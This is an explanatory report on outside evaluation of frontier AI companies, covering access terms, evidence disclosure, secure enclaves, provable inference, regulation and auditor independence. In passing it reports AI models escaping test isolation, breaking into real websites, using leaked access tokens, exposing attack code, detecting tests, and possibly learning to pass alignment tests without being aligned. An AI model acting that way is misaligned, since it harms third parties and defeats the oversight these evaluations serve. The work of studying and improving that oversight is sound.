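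Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the system's records or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say that the company had refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip or an honest mistake as fact. It also gives OpenAI considerable influence over any finding that has left no written record. An engineer who is not on the approved list can't raise the matter privately at all.

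The published terms at the two companies differ in several ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with Accenture and SecureBio also working as evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like" for METR, including internal tools | Set for each project; Transluce says its access is not employee-like |
| Time | Eleven weeks for METR's assessment of acceleration | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
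| Contact with staff | About fifteen interviews in METR's assessment | Apollo Research may speak to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but in Apollo Research's case not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What evaluators may say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affected the conclusions |
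| Unreleased models | METR's published analysis includes them | Transluce may not publish results about them |
| Payment | None to METR, apart from free use of models; Anthropic pays Accenture | None to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |

Evaluators moved inside AI companies mainly to study risks that arise before release, but Transluce's terms let it publish results only about models that OpenAI has already released. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. The committee may therefore be able to act on a problem that the public never hears about.

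Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots." Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but thinks the company may be retreating from the pledge. In its announcement, OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, and does not mention Altman's pledge.

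OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can obtain statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

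This is a fair defence of a first attempt, and some of the projects go further than pre-release tests. METR's access to a whole training run could reveal problems that don't show in the finished model. But a lack of industry standards doesn't explain why these terms differ from Altman's own words. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no access to Slack would struggle to do the job.

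### Should the public get the evidence or a verdict?

People outside Anthropic and OpenAI can read what the evaluators publish, but how useful that is depends partly on whether it includes the evidence or only a verdict. Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence as possible in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), a personal essay from September. Brookings, a US research institute, drew a similar distinction in the title of its article *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

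A verdict is most useful when everyone agrees on the question and how to answer it, and Amodei's comparison with banking works best in those cases. A bank supervisor can check whether a bank holds the required capital, and customers benefit from the answer without reading the accounts. Similarly, an embedded evaluator could confirm that an AI company monitored all of its internal agents in a given month, as it had promised, and people who trusted the evaluator would not need to see the records.

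Cotra thinks that on most questions about losing control of AI, companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on a company's alignment tests might only mean that the model learned to pass them in training. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work less like auditors who approve a company's claims and more like scientists who form hypotheses and gather new evidence.

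Cotra thinks publishing this evidence would help companies learn from one another, since social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. It would also let outside scientists help set safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone at an AI company, but they would gain much less from faster progress. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators, so a company could not easily get away with choosing a friendly one.

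In its October announcement, Anthropic also says it wants evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", not just verdicts, but that some of the information they see could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Cotra accepts that secrecy and limited staff time make complete transparency impossible. The disagreement is mainly about how much to hold back and who decides.

METR's reports vary in how well they let readers judge the findings for themselves. In its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks that a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as Cotra can. Readers cannot do this with the assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, which came just over two months later. An explanation of how one attack happened probably helps competitors less than data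 on how to train a better model, so evaluators may find it easier to be open about accidents than about the pace of research.

Sharing the full evidence with a small group is a possible compromise, and OpenAI has agreed to it for Transluce's report. A board committee that can read all the evidence can question Transluce's reasoning and press OpenAI's executives. But the full evidence still doesn't reach rival companies or outside scientists, the audiences Cotra most wants to see it.

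## How can outsiders examine a model without leaking it?

Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence because competitors could have used it. The same worry limits what companies let evaluators handle. Whoever steals a model's weights can run the model without safeguards, and the company can't get the weights back. But evaluators also have secrets, which most arrangements for outside testing protect badly.

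### What each side wants to hide

Developers guard the weights most closely because the weights are the product of an expensive training run. They also protect trade secrets, such as the model's architecture and training methods. Details of the safeguards would help people bypass them, and some test results are dangerous, such as a transcript in which a model without safeguards explains how to make a pathogen. Training data may include users' private content, which privacy law can prevent a company from sharing. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) give another, less respectable motive for hiding training data, which is that it makes a company harder to sue for copyright infringement.

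The evaluator mainly needs to keep the test itself secret, because it loses its value if the questions get into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A company could also cheat on purpose, as Volkswagen did with software in its cars that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

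They define the conflict with sets. Each side has private information, P, that it wants to hide from the other, and required information, R, that it needs from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, a "mutual privacy problem" exists when P<sub>M</sub> overlaps with R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> overlaps with R<sub>M</sub>. The first overlap arises because evaluators want to see weights and training data. The second is less obvious. The owner wants to know that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and handling its secrets safely, and it may have to watch their work to find out, even though it doesn't need to read the test questions.

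Evaluators can test a model through the company's own interface without receiving the weights, but they must trust the company not to record their questions. Some developers offer "zero data retention", but evaluators may have no way to verify it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

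Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to giving evaluators more privacy. The first is that the public can't easily scrutinise secret tests, so a bad evaluator might escape notice. They suggest that an accreditation body could inspect evaluators' methods, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. The second is that developers can't help evaluators as much if they don't know their plans. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather have the company give evaluators more information and accept that they will sometimes rediscover what it already knows, though evaluators who have only ten days with a model would lose valuable time this way.

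### Have outside evaluators leaked anything?

The clearest case of a model leaking through outside access came in 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

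More recent incidents at METR did less damage. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had written (METR, 2026). A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key, and used the key for three weeks. The key gave access only to public models. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, although the developer had given METR the credits for free. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also uses many tokens, and nobody could set a spending limit on the key.

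In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. During the same period, an independent security researcher reported a bug in METR's public transcript viewer that exposed unpublished data. METR had meant to keep only less sensitive material there but accidentally included some sensitive output, a category that covers unreleased models and hidden reasoning. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or took anything.

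METR called both incidents near-misses, and has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. The sensitive material it lists includes access keys, transcripts and companies' trade secrets, but not model weights. Someone who stole a key could therefore use a model until the key was cancelled, but couldn't copy the model itself.

Outside tests have also harmed people who had nothing to do with them. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two organisations that were testing its models' hacking skills. One of them, UK AISI, had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off the filters against cyberattacks. While trying to break into a simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's model had left in public view, opened accounts with outside services, and made a server containing attack code reachable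 from the internet. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

The models at the security firm Irregular were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them. In one exercise, the made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into that site. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes three break-ins by Claude models to a similar mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment.

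OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its terms for outside testing. The review was to cover when evaluators may use the internet or lower a model's safeguards, how they should isolate and monitor the model, when they must stop, and how quickly they must report an incident. The rules were not final, but the plan suggested that evaluators would face stricter conditions. OpenAI also had security problems of its own. According to Anthropic, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI treats that attack as separate from the incidents at its outside testers, so stricter terms for them would not have prevented it.

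### Research interfaces and on-site work

A company can let evaluators study a model's internals without giving them the weights. With a research interface, an evaluator might write a program that records the activity of one layer while the model reads 1,000 prompts, then trains a lie detector on the recordings. The company checks the program, runs it on its own servers and sends back the agreed results. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call such access "de facto white-box" if evaluators can run any process they like on the model without copying it.

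Even limited results can reveal trade secrets. In its last step, a language model uses a fixed linear rule to turn a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 8,000 numbers, the scores can vary in at most 8,000 independent ways, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects a little over 8,000 full sets of scores can calculate the list's length, which the company may not have disclosed. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could deal with this risk, perhaps together with software that detects suspicious query patterns.

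A research interface gives the evaluator much less protection. The company runs the program, so it can usually read the evaluator's questions, and some designs require it to approve all the evaluator's code. The evaluator also has to trust that the company ran the program on the right model and returned the real results.

Evaluators can also work on the company's premises and computers, where the company can stop them from copying files. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". It has since become feasible at two companies, at least for selected evaluators. METR staff have worked inside Anthropic, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR spent six days on site at OpenAI. On-site work suits investigations that depend on internal records and interviews, but it is a poor way to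 run a secret test because the company can monitor its own machines. The company also has to trust evaluators not to repeat what they remember.

A neutral intermediary could hold both the model and the questions and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but Bucknall and colleagues expect it to be politically difficult because developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

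### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave does a similar job with hardware: it is a protected part of a computer that can process data without letting the computer's owner read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to create a private key for signing messages. Anyone can check those signatures against the manufacturer's certificates. Each time the enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, so someone inspecting it from outside would see only scrambled data.

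Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave sends the test questions to the developer. The chip therefore calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the software does. The chip signs these hashes in a report, a step called attestation, and both sides compare them with the hashes of the software they agreed to use. Ideally the software is public, so that anyone can rebuild it and get the same hashes. If it isn't, both sides know that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does.

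The developer may still not want to show the evaluator the code that runs the model. Trask and colleagues propose that each side hide the sensitive parts of its code and let the enclave check what those parts can do. The hidden code may use only approved functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of them can send data out.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. The two sides used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a biology dataset as stand-ins for their real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the work. Secrecy was incomplete because Anthropic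 could read the evaluation code and the researcher could see the model's architecture.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In 2026, Google DeepMind and outside evaluators used OpenMined's software with real secrets on both sides. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this as a world first. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One of the evaluators was AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. Its evaluation used the following procedure:

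1. Google prepared the weights and the code that runs the model. AVERI took its prompts from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
2. One side starts the enclave, in this case on a Google Cloud machine with a single Nvidia H100 chip. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
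3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hashes and checks them.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Google sends the weights, and AVERI the prompts, through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from any hidden parts. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
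7. Gemini answers the prompts inside the enclave. AVERI decrypts the replies and its staff judge them. The enclave then shuts down.

AVERI received the replies but not the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Trask and colleagues describe the method but give no scores for Gemini, so their paper is evidence about enclaves, not the model.

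AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Normally, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to break into an enclave. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company AVERI was hiding its prompts from, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not rebuild part of the operating system to check its hash. AVERI also accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code that ran, because Google found it too hard to remove all its proprietary code. The enclave therefore protected better against an accidental leak into Google's logs or training data than against deliberate deception by Google.

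Physical attacks are another weakness. Recent enclaves have given up some resistance to them in return for speed, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. They now slow computation by less than 5 per cent. The largest models need many machines, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between those machines might reveal something about the model. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

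An enclave can't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. The enclave also doesn't show that the model inside is the one customers use, because a company could upload a safer version.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptographic proofs could close that last gap. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) is mainly about a customer's version of the problem, where a service might secretly use a cheaper model than the one it claims to offer, and the customer can't reliably tell from the replies. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, lets the provider prove which model it used.

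The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the provider can't later switch to different ones without detection. For each reply, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced it from the given prompt. The customer's software can check the proof without the weights. Anthropic uses a type of proof called a zkSNARK. The "zk" stands for "zero-knowledge", meaning the proof reveals nothing beyond the fact it proves.

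If evaluators tested a model under a published commitment to its weights, customers could check that their replies came from those weights. The evaluators would not have to trust the company about which model it had tested or sold.

Proofs still add a large overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times ordinary use. If prices rose in proportion, 3,000 questions about medicines that now cost $62 on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost between $4,300 and $5,900. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. This is a large improvement since February, when *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best available proofs as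 thousands of times slower than running a model normally.

Spot checks might make proofs practical by reducing the number needed, if a provider could generate them later on request. If the provider had used the wrong model for 5 per cent of replies, a customer who demanded proofs for 100 randomly chosen replies would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of catching it, or about 99.4 per cent.

This kind of proof does not hide the evaluator's questions, because the provider still runs the model and sees the prompts. It also does not show that the model is safe, or that the company has kept the same filters around it. Evaluators who wanted to keep their questions secret and also have proof of the model's identity would need to combine methods.

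### RUSI's framework for secure access

Most evaluations don't yet use enclaves or proofs, so their security depends on more ordinary precautions. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert drew up their framework for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. It covers seven risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the company built it;
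- tampering with the model;
- getting round its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- theft of passwords or access keys;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

The framework rates each risk as low, medium or high for different kinds of access. Permission to change a model's weights is the most dangerous overall, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Querying the model and seeing evaluation results are the least dangerous overall, but no type of access is free of risk. Evaluation results, for example, get a high rating for accidental exposure, which nearly happened at METR in May. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want companies and evaluators to revise them as evidence comes in.

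They recommend three kinds of protection. Technical measures include enclaves, hardware security keys and access that expires automatically. Procedures include security training and regular checks on who still has access. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. Some of these measures are cheap, and an access key that expired after a few days would have limited METR's loss in March.

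The framework's recommendations for the whole field are a common vocabulary for levels of access, shared security standards, and regular revision as companies and evaluators learn from incidents. One suggested vocabulary is the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

Some of these recommendations conflict with the evaluator's need for privacy. To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues suggest that companies and evaluators log and review testing sessions, and that developers look for suspicious patterns in the queries. Both measures could expose the test questions to the developer. An enclave would keep the questions private, but would also make it harder for the developer to notice an evaluator trying to copy the model through its replies.

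RUSI's summary of the framework begins with the warning "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation." The incidents of 2026 support that advice. They justified expiring keys, isolated test environments and faster reporting, but none of them involved an outside evaluator losing a model's weights. A company that refuses deeper access on security grounds should therefore have to explain why a research interface, on-site work or an enclave would not be safe enough.

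## Who can require outside evaluation, and what keeps evaluators independent?

In most places, a developer can legally refuse outside evaluation. The European Union comes closest to requiring it. California and New York ask companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, and the US federal government relies on companies' promises. Even where a company must use an outside evaluator, it usually chooses which one.

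### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including through simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

That requirement is in the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. The Code allows two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip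 it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint any. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code requires companies to give evaluators access only "as appropriate". Its examples include access to a model's internal activity, gradients, token probabilities, raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company also judges, at least at first, whether its new model is similar enough to an old one to be exempt from outside evaluation.

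After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, much like the protection in the safe harbour proposal. This protects only evaluators the company has accepted, not everyone with an account.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before then it had to negotiate, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*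 (2026) reports that the Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic in early June for access to its Mythos model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most heavily to developers that train the largest models and have revenues above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

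An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 and also relies on disclosure. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws face opposition from the federal government. In January 2026, the US Department of Justice set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

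### Government testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to require developers to provide access to their models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through agreements, the first of which gave it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Not needing developers' money helps government evaluators stay independent, but they still rely on developers' cooperation for access.

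In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for vetting advanced AI models. The government can examine a model's national security risks for up to a month before release, but developers choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026). According to the Center for American Progress (2026), the order covers general-purpose models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones.

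In August the White House said it had no plans to publish its AI model evaluation framework and would share the details only with a select group of companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework to write good laws, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's own reviews. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what a model was tested for or what would have counted as failing.

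### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control, set out by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use;
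- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though it mentions possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that each company appoints its own auditor and that several of the practices were already in place at the companies that signed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

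Seven companies made similar voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of these called for third-party oversight but gave no details of who would do the auditing. The accord is a little more specific because it names a body that should receive the auditor's findings and act on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since cited the accord when announcing embedded evaluators.

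### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three stronger plans, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them that day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

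Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have no national standard for passing or failing a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give evaluations much more force.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would come closest to the bank supervisors Amodei described, because they would be there by legal right rather than at the company's invitation. The act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, giving companies a financial reason to want problems found early. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

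### What happened when Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

Requiring companies to hire outside evaluators can produce worthless evaluations if each company chooses and pays its own evaluator. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. An auditor who reports too many violations may lose customers to one who reports fewer.

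Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules. These factories could no longer choose their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements, a step called a back-check, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

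Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

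Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, which suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives rather than the auditors' characters. The trial doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the factories got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy in AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could pay evaluators from it. Anthropic has said it would prefer something like this.

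Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could all take the same measurements, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an organisation that is good at testing for biological weapons may know little about deception. Choosing at random among two or three qualified groups would still stop a company from always picking the friendliest one.

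Back-checks are also more likely to catch an auditor who falsifies many reports. If inspectors repeat one audit in five, the chance that they check at least one of ten falsified reports is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For an evaluator who writes only three reports a year and falsifies all of them, the chance is 49 per cent. With so few reports, a second team could reasonably check every one, provided the developer kept the same checkpoint and records available.

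The biggest difference is that the auditors measured particle levels, which can be compared with a legal limit, and the regulator can punish a factory that exceeds it. Most claims about losing control of AI are too vague to be tested against a limit like this, as Cotra argues, so a back-check often wouldn't show which of two honest teams was right.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Four days after Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit evaluators, SE Gyges published an essay arguing on four grounds that METR was not a meaningful check on Anthropic.

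Gyges thinks the most serious conflict of interest is personal. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably not meet that standard.

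METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a financial link between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR grew out of an organisation that Coefficient Giving funded, and recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving also funded. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

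METR is also small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. Finally, Anthropic can take away any power METR has. It can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges ranks this objection last, although it may be the hardest to answer.

METR's criticism in May of Anthropic's case about Opus 4.6 is fairly good evidence that METR isn't lenient with companies it is friendly with. But METR has also agreed each time that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. Nobody has yet seen how METR or Anthropic would respond if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

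METR's access terms are also better than Gyges feared in that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes these terms from the company. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment METR published in November, perhaps because that work began before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR's next reports should show which rule applies.

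METR can do more with 35 people than it once could because AI does much of the reading. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the team used about $400,000 in credits for AI models. It repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the team's usage limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. OpenAI agreed, but a less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation by leaving the limit unchanged. The investigators also had to worry about whether the AI was summarising the evidence truthfully.

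METR has little answer to the last objection and hasn't really tried to give one. Well before this dispute, it clarified that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or that it provides meaningful oversight. Much of Gyges's complaint is therefore about Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, which implies a stronger role than METR claims. METR can use its access to inform the public and embarrass Anthropic, but it can't make Anthropic do anything.

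Replacing METR with a conventional auditor would solve only part of the problem. Accenture probably has fewer friends at Anthropic, but Anthropic pays it, and that arrangement failed in Gujarat. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest safeguards against both personal and financial pressure. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. People who move between an AI company and an auditor would have to wait before working on that company's audits. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they examine.

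### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external filters switched off. They published their results on the same day in August.

Each company reported some results favourable to the other. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at putting developers' instructions ahead of conflicting ones from users. On questions designed to catch models making up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and gave more wrong answers.

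A rival company has the skill, computing power and test designs that small evaluators lack. It doesn't depend on the company it tests for income, and it has a reason to look for faults. But a company that expects to be tested in return might hold back criticism, and readers can't easily tell whether it has done so. Commercial disputes can also interfere with testing. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing.

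The two companies tested models that were already on sale, so the exercise couldn't have delayed a release. Neither company would be likely to show a competitor the training records and internal plans that METR saw at Anthropic. Cross-testing works best as an addition to other evaluations, particularly for finding blind spots in a company's own tests.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest evaluation may support only a modest conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit left unverified and how confident others can be in its conclusions. An AAL depends on the whole company as well as the model. The levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed instead describe which parts of a model an evaluator can access.

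At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and consider risks across the organisation, including those from models that only its staff use. At AAL-3, they take even less for granted. At AAL-4, they monitor the company continuously and can rule out deception about anything important.

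Suppose a company claims that it filters every request about pathogens. An AAL-1 auditor might send test requests to the product and read the company's description of its filters. An AAL-2 auditor could also check internal records and interview the staff who run the filters. To reach AAL-4, an auditor would have to rule out false records and a second, unfiltered system hidden by the company.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's work inside Anthropic this autumn looks closer to AAL-2, since it drew on interviews and internal data and concerned the company's research as a whole. Transluce's six-week review of some of OpenAI's tests looks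 more like AAL-1. However, neither organisation has claimed a level, and work by evaluators that one company chose can't show that the whole industry has reached a higher level.

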